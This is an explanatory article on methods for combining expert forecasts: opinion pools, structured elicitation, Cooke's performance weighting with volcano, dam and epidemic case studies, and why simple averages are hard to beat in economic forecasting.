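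The headline figures are medians, so they describe a typical economist and would mislead a reader who cares mainly about extreme outcomes. A minority with much higher forecasts could raise them further without changing any of the medians. The size of that minority matters to a government deciding whether to prepare for very fast growth.

The pool includes the minority's forecasts but hides how much the economists disagree. A 5.0% chance could mean that every economist gave about 5%, or that one in ten gave 50% and the rest gave 0%. Because of the 10% cap, the pool also treats 11% growth the same as 30% growth. The bell curves behind it probably understate the chance of extreme growth for anyone who thinks it unlikely but possible. Publishing the individual distributions alongside both summaries would solve most of these problems.

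### The logarithmic pool and extremising

Some analysts multiply the experts' distributions instead of adding them. In the logarithmic pool, the analyst raises each expert's probability density to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product so that the total probability is one. The pool favours values that every expert finds plausible. For Nora and Victor, with equal weights, it gives a bell curve with a mean of 3.25% and a standard deviation of 1.3 points. This is close to Nora's forecast because she is more certain. The combined chance of growth above 10% is about one in four million.

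The logarithmic pool is risky when one expert may be badly wrong. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, point out that a single expert who gives a value zero probability rules it out for the whole panel. If two experts' ranges barely overlap, the pool can also put most of its probability between them, where neither expert expects the truth to be.

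For yes-or-no questions, the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds. If one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives 10%, their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, and the geometric mean is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%. An online essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, recommends the plain average of 5.5% for someone who doesn't know which expert to trust. The plain average is right if one of the two experts has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that one. The geometric mean makes more sense when both experts are competent and have different evidence.

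Extremising pushes a combined probability further from 50%. Suppose ten doctors each see a different test result and each gives a 70% chance that a patient has a disease. Together they have much more evidence than any one of them, so the combined chance should be above 70%. One way to raise it is to square the odds, which turns 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or 84%. Philip Tetlock and Ville Satopää helped develop a refined version, which the University of York's *Forecasting and the wisdom of crowds* describes as a way to find small groups of especially well-informed forecasters.

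Extremising improves a crowd's forecast when the crowd is too cautious and worsens it when the crowd is overconfident. It also lowers small probabilities. Squaring the odds on Nora and Victor's 25% chance of growth above 10% would reduce that chance to 10%. Economists working on AI mostly read the same few studies, so they have much less separate evidence than the ten doctors, and there is little reason to extremise their forecasts.

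Trimming, a gentler adjustment, leaves some experts' distributions out of the pool. *Too Many Expert Opinions in the Bunch*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, explains that a diverse panel can improve the average best guess but harm the pooled probabilities. An analyst can narrow a linear pool by leaving out the most extreme distributions, or widen it by leaving out the most central ones. If the experts form two unequal camps, however, leaving out the most extreme distributions may remove the whole smaller camp.

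### Letting experts talk first

Combining Nora's and Victor's forecasts with a formula doesn't show whether they disagree about AI or understood the question differently. Several methods let experts learn from each other before their answers are combined.

- **Delphi.** Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, a facilitator tells them how the others answered, and they answer again. The method originally aimed at consensus after a few rounds, but many modern versions don't.
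- **SHELF**, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. Experts practise on a trial question, declare their interests and describe their evidence. Each then gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles. A facilitator shows everybody the resulting curves, and the group discusses them and agrees on one distribution. To make agreement easier, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
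- **IDEA**, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts answer alone, see one another's answers and discuss the reasons. Then each gives a second answer anonymously, and the analyst combines those answers with a formula. Nobody has to agree.

Delphi has a mixed record. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that answers often converge over the rounds without becoming more accurate. Accuracy seems to improve only when experts see the reasons behind other people's answers as well as the answers. In face-to-face discussion, a confident or senior member can sway the rest, and groups can become more certain than their evidence justifies.

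Williams and colleagues are among the few researchers who have compared SHELF directly with formulas. In 2019 three specialists answered ten seed questions about motor neurone disease, first alone and then as a group using SHELF. To test performance weights, the researchers combined the specialists' individual answers to each question using weights based on their answers to the other nine.

| | Best single expert | Equal linear pool | Performance weights | SHELF |
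|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the median (lower is better) | 24.7 | 26.6 | 14.7 | 18.8 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 40.2 | 37.3 | 36.3 | 34.9 |
| Quadratic score (higher is better) | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on the logarithmic and quadratic scores, which reward a distribution for putting a high density on the true value. Part of the gain seems to have come from clearing up a misunderstanding. One expert's answers were far from the others' on the four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages, and discussion brought them closer. SHELF also gave narrower ranges, which would have lowered its scores if the group had been wrong. The test is too small to generalise from, with three experts and ten questions, and the experts had already thought about every question once before the group met.

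Hanea and colleagues had far more data, from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants used IDEA to give probabilities for up to 155 events, most of which resolved within a year. They found that participants' answers were about as dependent on one another after discussion as before, although critics worry that discussion makes experts' errors more alike and so makes combining their forecasts less useful. They also found some support for the idea that discussion improves individual answers, but the questions were about events such as the release of a prisoner, and feedback came much sooner than it would for a forecast of growth in 2050.

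For a panel of people like Nora and Victor, IDEA has an advantage over SHELF. Discussion could show whether Victor assumes cheap, capable robots that Nora has left out, and both could revise their forecasts. If they still disagreed, under SHELF they would be asked for a single curve, which might be a compromise that neither believes. Under IDEA, the analyst would keep both curves but would still have to choose between a linear pool and quantile averaging to combine them.

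## Has performance weighting worked for volcanoes, dams and epidemics?

Analysts turn to experts when they can't measure the answer, so they seldom learn whether performance weights gave a better forecast than equal weights would have. In a few cases, later events tested forecasts made with the classical model. Most of the evidence on the model comes from comparisons across dozens of studies, in which researchers scored combined forecasts on the seed questions.

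### The Montserrat volcano

In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe, a French island in the Caribbean, ordered an evacuation that lasted several months, but the eruption they feared never came. Volcanologists had disagreed in public, and their field lost credibility. The risk consultant Willy Aspinall and his colleague Gordon Woo later suggested that scientists use the classical model in such a crisis. Aspinall (2006) recounts in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* that they soon had the chance, when the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active in July 1995 after 400 quiet years.

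The volcano covers a third of a small island, so the scientists monitoring it had to advise on where people could safely live. They disagreed about what it would do next. According to Resources for the Future's *The Cooke Method* (2010), a group of volcanologists used Cooke's model to give the authorities guidance within two hours, including the percentage chance of a violent explosion.

More than seventy scientists and technicians took part over the next ten years. Aspinall thinks a traditional hierarchy would have ignored the local technicians, although many had dealt with the eruption more directly than the visiting scientists had. Answering in semi-confidence also let people give their true opinions on life-and-death questions.

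The team wrote the seed questions in a hurry in the first weeks of the crisis. One was about the share of deaths worldwide caused by pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot gas and ash, and another was about the cost of a well-known evacuation. For the target questions, experts estimated the chance of events such as an explosion or a large collapse of the lava dome, usually over the following year. Analysts used the answers to simulate how many people might die and to estimate, for example, how much a larger exclusion zone would reduce the risk.

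On Montserrat, the full scoring rule gave the best expert 48,000 times the weight of the worst. Aspinall describes a way to flatten such weights, in which the analyst multiplies 2N × I, the quantity behind the calibration score, by a number below one called the power of the test. This amounts to scoring the experts as if they had answered fewer questions. For experts A and B, 2N × I was 0.89 and 15.01. At a power of one third, these become 0.30 and 5.00, and the calibration scores become 0.96 and 0.17. A's score is then less than six times B's, instead of 460 times. On Montserrat, the same change cut the ratio from 48,000 to 27. Aspinall says that people who commission a study often find the flatter weights easier to accept. However, the combined forecast has wider ranges, because it takes in more of the extreme answers.

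Montserrat is unusual because researchers could check many of the target forecasts against what happened. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, compared 110 of the probabilities with outcomes using the Brier skill score, which is positive when a forecast has a smaller squared error than a baseline forecast. Of the 75 probabilities that mattered most for people's safety, 83% beat an uninformed baseline. No event was larger or more intense than the scientists had allowed for. The volcano had killed nobody since June 1997, when a pyroclastic flow killed nineteen people inside the exclusion zone.

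Tadini (2022), in *Structured elicitation at Piton de la Fournaise volcano*, calls Montserrat the classic success of structured elicitation in a volcanic crisis. The forecasts seem to have been useful, but Aspinall and Wadge compared them with an uninformed baseline, not an equally weighted pool, so we can learn little from the test about whether the weights helped. They also write that few if any decisions to move the zone boundaries can be linked directly to the committee's advice, though most were in line with it.

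### Erosion inside British dams

Internal erosion happens when water seeping through an earth dam carries out material from inside. Engineers need to know how long they would have between noticing the erosion and the dam failing, but they have few direct measurements. For a British government project, Brown and Aspinall (2004), in *Use of expert opinion elicitation to quantify the internal erosion process*, asked a panel 11 seed questions and 63 target questions. The final panel of eleven had two members from dam owners, two academics and seven consultants.

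Brown and Aspinall had trouble finding seed questions that covered the subject and most of the experts couldn't already answer. They made the panel finish every question during the workshop so nobody could look up the answers.

On some questions, the experts in the first workshop split into a group with high estimates and a group with low ones, much as Nora and Victor did in forecasting growth. Brown and Aspinall held a second workshop with more technical discussion and a wider panel, and most of the splits disappeared. The discussion, the new members or both could have caused the change.

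The project's owners wanted most of the panel to count, so the analysts set the cut-off so that at least six of the eleven experts had some weight. The highest-weighted expert had about nine times the weight of the sixth, and the other five had none. For one typical question, Aspinall shows that pooling all eleven gave a median of 987 and a 90% range of 17.5 to 22,000, while pooling the top six gave a median of 1,470 and a range of 50.8 to 25,000. He found that the differences were generally modest because the five excluded experts had had little weight to begin with.

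The experts at the first workshop also rated one another, and these ratings differed a good deal from their scores on the seed questions. Some well-regarded experts scored badly, while some who seemed hesitant judged their own uncertainty well. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six other panels in which experts' ratings of each other matched experience and publications but not performance. This is a good practical argument for seed questions, because organisers who don't test experts usually choose them by reputation.

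The panel's target answers are harder to judge. For dams with a core of puddled clay, the panel estimated that erosion would destroy the fastest-failing 2% in less than a day and the slowest 2% in about four months. Brown and Aspinall also sent a questionnaire to the British dam industry, and 19 respondents described 34 serious incidents. They estimated that 75% of those dams would have lasted longer than four months if nobody had intervened. Nobody knows which of these very different estimates is closer to the truth, because engineers did intervene. The questionnaire may make dams look safer than they are, since it covered near misses, in which somebody had time to act.

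### Foodborne disease and COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted to know how much disease people catch from food, which is difficult to estimate because most of the hazards also spread through water, animals or other people. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes how a WHO group used the classical model to estimate each route's share for eleven diarrhoeal diseases, seven other infections and lead in 14 regions. The analysts chose experts partly for their international experience and scored them on seed questions from the experts' own fields. According to *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, the group needed both the shares and estimates of uncertainty that it could defend. Hoffmann, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2017) extended the work to particular foods in *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific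 foods*.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the study used 72 experts on 134 panels. Each expert sat on several panels, so one person's luck on the seed questions could affect many estimates.

An elicitation at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention included a seed question, one with a known answer, about how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200. Cooke and colleagues report that the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the equally weighted and performance-weighted linear pools were both quite close to 200. On this question, averaging probabilities instead of best guesses greatly improved accuracy, and performance weighting added little.

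The COVID-19 panel used a different procedure, described in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. In a series of surveys, experts gave the smallest, most likely and largest value for each quantity. The researchers turned these into a triangular distribution, which peaks at the most likely value and falls to zero at the other two. If an expert answered 10, 30 and 50, the 90% range would run from about 16 to 44. Values above 50 would have zero probability, which is a strong claim early in a pandemic, although pooling many experts softens it.

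The researchers combined the triangles in an equally weighted linear pool and also used a statistical model that weighted experts differently. They concluded that the project produced rapid, calibrated forecasts, which is encouraging for expert panels in a crisis but is not evidence for the classical model.

### How these fields differ from economics

Volcanologists study physical processes that change little from decade to decade, and they can learn from similar volcanoes elsewhere. The Montserrat committee usually met every six months and made forecasts for about a year ahead, so its members could see their mistakes and adjust. Economists forecasting AI's effects in 2050 will get no such feedback for decades, and those effects will depend on what firms, workers and governments decide to do.

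Colson and Cooke say that the ideal subject for elicitation is something measurable in principle but not in practice, such as how poisonous a new substance is to humans. Citing the risk analyst Granger Morgan, they also warn that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. AI's effect on growth looks closer to the second case.

The contrast is weaker for dams, because dam engineers also rarely see their target forecasts tested. Their study therefore had the same weakness that one on AI would have. Good seed questions weren't plentiful in the physical fields, and economists have far more published data. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, for instance, the facilitator tested experts on past changes in food prices and asked them to forecast future ones. The seeds closely resembled the targets, although Brexit itself was new.

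### The record across 49 studies

Cooke and colleagues' 49 studies from after 2006 contain 580 seed questions, on subjects from Icelandic eruptions to airport safety and children's health insurance. The dam study was too early to be included, and the collection also leaves out Montserrat and the WHO project. Colson and Cooke had left the last two out of an earlier set of 33 studies because the same experts sat on many panels, which makes the results hard to treat as independent.

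About three-quarters of the 530 experts had a calibration score below 0.05, far more than chance can explain. In the earlier set of 33 studies, more than half of the experts scored below 0.005 and about a third scored below 0.0001. These were established specialists, so people evidently don't learn how uncertain to be about a subject just by knowing it. Still, about 80% of the studies had at least one expert who passed.

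Cooke and colleagues' comparison of single-number forecasts also covered performance weights. For each of 570 seed questions, they divided the error of the experts' averaged medians by the error of a linear pool's median, then took the geometric mean of these ratios. The ratio was 1.46 for equally weighted pools and 1.65 for performance-weighted ones. They describe these results as improvements of 46% and 65%, but the percentages show how much larger the error of the averaged medians typically was, not how much the pools reduced it. The table sets the error of the averaged medians at 100.

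| How the analyst gets a single number | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Average of the experts' medians | 100 |
| Median of an equally weighted linear pool | 68 |
| Median of a performance-weighted linear pool | 61 |

Pooling probabilities with equal weights cuts the error by about 32%, and pooling them with performance weights cuts it by about 39%. Most of the gain comes from asking experts for ranges and pooling them. Switching from equal to performance weights reduces the remaining error by about 12%.

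Even that 12% is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), gave the improvements as 58% and 29%, so the advantage of weighting depends on details of the data and calculation. The comparison also appears to use the same seed questions that set the weights, which favours performance weighting.

### Testing the weights on other questions

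Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies when analysts scored both on the questions used to set the weights. This is a weak test because the analyst usually chooses the cut-off that gives the best score on those same questions. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen asked how well the weights would do on new questions.

Clemen removed one seed question, set the weights using the others, scored the resulting forecast on the removed question, and repeated this for every question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he tried. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least 9 about one time in five. Lin and Cheng extended the test and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke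 say that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those produced by the standard software.

Cooke's main reply is that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. In his example, two experts predict coin tosses. One gives heads an 80% chance and the other 20%. After five heads and five tails, both deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the evidence favours the first expert by four to one, and the combined chance of heads rises to 68%. The analyst then scores that forecast on the missing tail, which it gave only a 32% chance. When the analyst does this for each of the ten tosses, the resulting forecasts give the actual outcomes about a hundredth of the probability that the original forecast did.

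Cooke is right that removing a question shifts weight towards the experts who did worst on it. But the example also shows that one answer can change the weights a lot, which is a reason for caution when there are only ten seed questions.

Later tests removed several questions at a time. Colson and Cooke describe the most extensive one, in which Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) took 62 studies and tried every possible split of the seed questions into a training set, which sets the weights, and a test set. Ten questions can be split in 1,022 ways. Performance weights did significantly better than equal weights. The performance-weighted median was also closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million comparisons, but most of these reuse the same answers in different combinations, so they provide much less evidence than 75 million independent comparisons would.

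Colson and Cooke chose training sets with 80% of the seed questions. With ten questions, the analyst sets the weights using eight, scores them on the other two, and averages the scores over all 45 ways to choose the eight. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. In the larger collection they scored better in 42 of 49, which would happen less than once in five million times if the methods were equally good.

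Performance weights had a smaller advantage on held-out questions than on the original questions used to set them. On the original questions in the 33 studies, the product of calibration and information was about 3.4 times as high for performance weights as for equal weights. On held-out questions in the 49 studies, it was 1.6 times as high. The gain came entirely from narrower ranges. Performance weights had a lower average calibration score than equal weights (0.43 versus 0.54), but Colson and Cooke found that they roughly doubled the information score.

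A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5, so both methods score well, but a test with two questions can hardly reveal a bad forecaster. Someone whose 90% ranges miss both true values, one on each side, still scores 0.03, while someone who misses eight of ten, four on each side, scores 0.000005. The 0.43 is therefore only weak evidence that the narrower ranges are wide enough.

In the Great Lakes study, performance weighting gave weight to only two of the nine experts. The median estimates were similar under performance and equal weights, but the 90% ranges were 34% wider on average under equal weights.

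Cooke and colleagues found that performance weighting helps most when a panel has one very good member. Its combined score was 2.1 times that of equal weighting when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and only 1.2 times otherwise. In some studies, performance weighting did worse than equal weighting. In one, on surgical procedures in San Diego, it did worse for every size of training set.

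The weights can also be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 questions for training. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100%. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

### Which measure of success?

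The tests mostly judge the two methods by the product of calibration and information. Performance weights are based on the same product, so critics can object that the measure favors performance weighting. A method designed to score well on a measure will usually do so, even on new questions.

The comparisons of medians partly address this objection, because the weights don't reward experts for medians close to the truth. The 74% result also uses held-out questions. Results on other measures are more mixed. In Williams and colleagues' small test on motor neurone disease, performance weights did much better than equal weights on medians but not on the logarithmic and quadratic scores, so the size of the advantage may depend on the measure.

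Most of the evidence also comes from people who developed or used the method. Cooke is an author of the two largest summaries, and Mazzuchi worked on both the 62-study test and the 49-study paper. Cooke and Goossens compiled the database of earlier applications, and Aspinall and Tim Bedford were responsible for a quarter of its studies. However, these researchers published the data, which allowed Clemen and others to challenge the results.

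The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued more broadly in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2015 that unequal weights were unlikely to bring significant benefits, because a reliable and valid measure of expertise is so hard to construct. A reliable measure would give an expert about the same score each time, and a valid one would capture the skill that the target questions require.

The cross-validation results reasonably answer the objection about reliability, since experts who did well on most of the seed questions tended to do well on the rest. However, the ice-sheet study shows that reliability can still be poor within a single panel. Cross-validation can't answer the objection about validity, because it trains and tests only on seed questions.

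### Are the differences between experts only noise?

Cooke and colleagues tested what they call the random expert hypothesis, that differences in experts' scores come from luck, tiredness or an unfortunate choice of questions. If it is true, an analyst loses nothing by weighting experts equally. Researchers have applied the same method to a panel of growth economists.

The method compares the real panel with randomly scrambled versions of it. Suppose 15 experts have each answered ten questions. Separately for each question, the analyst randomly assigns the 15 answers to 15 invented experts, one each, so that every invented expert ends up with a mixture of real people's answers. The analyst then scores the invented experts and repeats the process 1,000 times. If the differences between the real experts are only noise, the real panel's scores should look like those of a typical scrambled panel.

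Scrambling the answers of good and bad experts lowers the panel's average calibration score, but scrambling the answers of equally good experts makes no systematic difference. For example, expert A's 90% ranges missed two of ten true values and expert B's missed six, so their calibration scores were 0.83 and 0.0018, an average of 0.42. If the analyst scrambles their answers, each invented expert will have about four misses, which give a score of only 0.10 when half are above the ranges and half below.

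If the hypothesis were true, the real panel's average calibration score would be above the 95th percentile of the scrambled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. Cooke and colleagues found this in 20 studies. The real average was above the scrambled median in 42 studies, compared with an expected half or so. They got similar results for the best score, the worst score and the spread of scores in each panel. The evidence was stronger for the worst scores than for the best, which suggests part of the benefit of weighting comes from removing consistently bad forecasters. They estimate that the hypothesis might hold in about one panel in five.

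These results make it very unlikely that the differences are only question-by-question luck. Cooke and colleagues argue that rejecting the hypothesis also refutes the idea that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights. This does not follow, because experts can differ in skill while ten questions measure the difference too poorly to be useful, and an equally weighted pool could then still give the better forecast. Direct comparisons on held-out questions are better evidence of which weighting works better.

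Scrambling also can't separate a lasting difference between experts from the effect of a bad day. An expert who was tired throughout the session would do badly on most of the ten questions, which would look like a lasting difference in the test. To tell the two apart, analysts would have to retest the same experts on another day with new questions.

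## Why is a simple average hard to beat in economic forecasting?

Performance weights usually beat equal weights on the panels from risk analysis. Economists have tried to weight forecasts by past accuracy since 1969, with much less success. In theory, a weighted average that favours the better forecasters should beat a plain average, but the plain average usually does about as well or better. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, named this the forecast combination puzzle.

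In most of this research, economists score best guesses by their squared errors, whereas the classical model scores ranges. But anyone who estimates weights from a short record faces the same difficulty.

### The best weight for two forecasters

Suppose Priya and Tom forecast growth every year, and neither is too high or too low on average. Priya's errors have a standard deviation s₁ of 1 percentage point and Tom's have a standard deviation s₂ of 1.2. Their errors have a correlation r of 0.8, because a surprise such as a recession catches them both. If an analyst gives Priya a weight of w and Tom the rest, the combined forecast's error has this variance:

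V = w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)r s₁s₂

Plotted against w, V is a U-shaped curve. The best weight is at the bottom, where the slope is zero:

2w s₁² − 2(1 − w)s₂² + 2(1 − 2w)r s₁s₂ = 0

Solving for w gives:

w = (s₂² − r s₁s₂) ÷ (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

Here r s₁s₂ is 0.96, so Priya's ideal weight is (1.44 − 0.96) ÷ (1 + 1.44 − 1.92), or about 0.92.

| Priya's weight | Standard deviation of the combined error, points | Compared with an equal split |
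|---|---|---|
| 0.92 (ideal) | 0.998 | 4.4% smaller |
| 1 (Priya alone) | 1.000 | 4.2% smaller |
| 0.5 (equal split) | 1.044 | |
| 0.08 (the ideal weights swapped) | 1.170 | 12% larger |

Although Tom's errors are 20% larger than Priya's, ideal weights are only slightly more accurate than a simple average. If the analyst mixes up the two forecasters and gives Tom the larger weight, the loss in accuracy is nearly three times as large as the gain from ideal weights.

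With two unbiased forecasters, a simple average is ideal when their errors are equally large. With more than two, the correlation between errors must also be the same for every pair, a condition that *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* (2021) takes from the economist Allan Timmermann.

### What a short record does to the weights

The analyst has to estimate s₁, s₂ and r from past errors. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and are independent from year to year. After ten years, Tom's record will look better than Priya's about 18% of the time. Priya's estimated weight will be right on average, but its standard deviation will be 0.49, so it will often be far too low or above 1.

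These mistakes raise the variance of the combined forecast's error by a factor of 1 + 1/(n − 2) on average, where n is the number of past forecasts. After ten forecasts, the error's standard deviation is 1.059, slightly worse than the 1.044 from an equal split. The analyst needs 13 forecasts to do better than an equal split, and after twenty the standard deviation is only 1.7% lower.

Larger panels need much longer records of past forecasts because the analyst has more weights to estimate. With ten forecasters and twenty past forecasts, estimated weights make the combined forecast's error variance 90% larger than ideal weights would. A simple average avoids this added variance because it has no weights to estimate.

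Timmermann gave this explanation of the puzzle in 2006, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that estimated weights are often further from the ideal weights than equal weights are. For Priya and Tom, the estimated weights are further off about 36% of the time after ten forecasts.

The calculation also assumes that Priya stays better than Tom, but Stock and Watson's results suggest that relative accuracy often changes. They combined forecasts of output growth in seven countries from 1959 to 1999, with each forecast based on one of up to 73 economic indicators per country. The accuracy of the individual forecasts was unstable over time and across countries. The most successful combinations, such as the plain average, reacted least to how well each forecast had done recently.

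### Tests on the European survey

Researchers often use the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters to test ways of combining forecasts. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tried trimmed averages, weights based on past performance, estimates of the ideal weights and several other methods. Few beat the plain average for GDP growth or unemployment. More beat it for inflation, but anyone who tries many methods will find some that win by luck. After allowing for this, Genre and colleagues cautioned against assuming that the gains would last.

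Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, tried to reduce the estimation problem by pulling weights towards equality. They used the previous 20 quarters to weight the 23 most regular respondents' forecasts of euro-area growth up to a year ahead. They had more forecasters than quarters and couldn't estimate the ideal weights directly, so they used the lasso, a kind of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero, and then averaged the forecasters who remained. On average, the lasso kept about three of the 23.

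| Forecasts of euro-area growth, 2000–2016 | Root mean square error, points |
|---|---|
| Best single forecaster | 1.40 |
| Lasso, then a plain average of those it kept | 1.40 |
| Plain average of all 23 | 1.50 |
| Median forecaster | 1.53 |
| Worst single forecaster | 1.74 |

Diebold and Shin chose the strength of the lasso's penalty after seeing the outcomes, which makes its gain of about 7% less impressive. Even with that advantage, the gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). They then averaged small subsets of forecasters directly, which needs no penalty, and reported that this beat the simple average and did about as well as the best single forecaster.

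*Double spike Dirichlet priors for structured weighting* (2020) shows how much hindsight matters in a later test on nearly the same data. A two-step lasso had an error of 1.54, compared with 1.50 for the plain average and 1.45 for a new Bayesian method. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) applies similar methods to probability forecasts and notes that the best results in its simulations also depend on hindsight.

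Small gains over a simple average are hard to confirm as well as to achieve. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), the variability of the underlying forecasting models can easily hide the difference that weights make.

### Are some economic forecasters really better?

Weights based on past accuracy help only if some forecasters are better than others and stay better. D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, studied 309 members of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2009, using much the same idea as Cooke's test with scrambled panels:

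1. They divided each forecaster's squared error by the panel's average squared error for that quarter, so nobody lost marks just for taking part in a difficult quarter. A score of 1 is average, and lower is better.
2. They averaged each forecaster's scores over all the quarters in which that person took part.
3. They scrambled the forecasts within each quarter 1,000 times and recalculated the averages each time.

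Many panellists had made only a few forecasts, so D'Agostino and colleagues looked separately at those with at least ten. In this group, the worst forecaster of the current quarter's output scored 6.7, whereas the worst score was between 2.0 and 3.4 in 90% of the shuffles. Some of the best forecasters also did better than luck would explain. But when they left out the worst fifth, the remaining scores looked much like the shuffled ones. They conclude that most of the panel had about equal ability, and suggest that the worst performers may not have taken the survey seriously.

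Later studies disagree. *Are Some Forecasters Really Better than Others?* (Hounyo and Lahiri, 2023) reran the test on the US survey, allowing for errors correlated between forecasters and from one quarter to the next, and found "convincing evidence" that some people are better. *Forecast performance in the ECB SPF* (Meyler, 2020) studied the European survey from 1999 to 2018. One-year forecasts made every quarter overlap, so one surprise can affect several in a row. After allowing for this, the paper found that the best forecasters were not significantly better than the others, and that the panel's consensus did best across all variables and horizons.

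Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, offer a possible reason for the mixed results. In the European survey, forecasters who did well on one variable tended to do well on others, but some were relatively more accurate in calm periods and others in volatile ones. If skill depends on conditions, weights based on accuracy in calm years could favour the wrong people when the economy changes.

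Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020), in *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, examined forecasts that Bloomberg had collected for 14 American economic series, mostly from the late 1990s or 2000s to 2019. Of 43 forecasters with long enough records, 42 were significantly better on at least one series than a simple model that predicts each series from its own last value. Only two were significantly better than the plain average of the forecasts on any series, and 36 were significantly worse on at least one. After allowing for the number of comparisons, they found no meaningful evidence that anyone could beat the average.

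Averaging itself brought only modest gains. For most of the series, the typical forecaster's mean squared error was 10–30% larger than that of the average forecast. If all the forecasters were equally good, that would imply correlations of roughly 0.77 to 0.91 between their errors, so the 0.8 assumed for Priya and Tom is realistic. Qu and colleagues used forecasts from the last week or so before each official release, when most forecasters would have had nearly the same information.

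### Newer methods

The method in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) does better than a simple average. It weights forecasters by their past accuracy, then lowers the weight of anyone whose current forecast is far from the others. Su, Guo and Zhang tested it on the US survey's forecasts of nominal GDP growth (growth before removing inflation) for the current and next quarters, from 2000 to mid-2025.

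| Method | Average scaled error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Record and current forecasts together | 1.054 |
| Plain average | 1.098 |
| Three methods using only the record | 1.102 to 1.111 |
| Regression of past outcomes on past forecasts | 1.886 |

The combined method cut the error by 4%, while weights based only on track records did slightly worse than the plain average. In another of their tests, on competition teams' forecasts of Walmart's sales, weights based on track records beat the plain average whenever there were ten or more teams, though by 4% at most.

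Language models can also combine forecasts. Ren and Wang gave Alibaba's Qwen model the European panel's forecasts and the actual figures for the past three quarters. They told it to favour accurate experts, correct for the experts' tendency to react late and take account of recent trends. Across all variables, the model's percentage errors for forecasts one year ahead were about 11% lower than the plain average's. For GDP growth alone, they were 23% lower, or 12% lower with a different measure of error. The model did not significantly improve forecasts of inflation or forecasts two years ahead. When Ren and Wang removed any one of the three instructions, the overall one-year improvement was no longer significant.

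These results are weak evidence that a language model can weight experts well. The instructions named the quarter to forecast, and Ren and Wang did not check whether the outcomes were in Qwen's training data. The model could also adjust the forecast to follow the trend, so some of the gain may not come from how it weighted the experts.

### Why forecasting tournaments give a different answer

The main evidence for lasting skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead. It competed in the US intelligence tournament that supplied Hanea and colleagues' data. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events in world politics, and each year the project labelled the top 2% "superforecasters". As a group, they stayed well ahead of the other volunteers the next year. If they had only been lucky, they would have fallen back towards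 the average. Some of their later success may have come from being put in teams with one another.

Weighting also helped in these tournaments. Su and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Atanasov and others that made the combined forecast more accurate by giving more weight to people with better records and to those who updated their forecasts more often on the question at hand. Because the study used both measures, the gain can't all be credited to the records.

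The tournaments differed from economic surveys in ways that make skill easier to detect:

- **More questions.** A participant could answer as many as 155 questions, whereas the average member of the US survey stayed for about twenty quarterly forecasts. With 155 past forecasts, an analyst could get more than nine-tenths of the possible gain from weighting Priya and Tom.
- **More varied questions.** An election in one country says little about a treaty elsewhere, so each question gives fresh evidence of skill. One recession can spoil a whole panel's growth forecasts for several quarters.
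- **Frequent updating.** Volunteers could revise their forecasts whenever news arrived, and some did so much more than others. Their records therefore measured effort as well as judgement. Members of the economic surveys answer once a quarter.
- **More diverse forecasters.** Volunteers had very different levels of knowledge and commitment. Professional forecasters have similar training and follow the same data, so there is less difference in skill to find.

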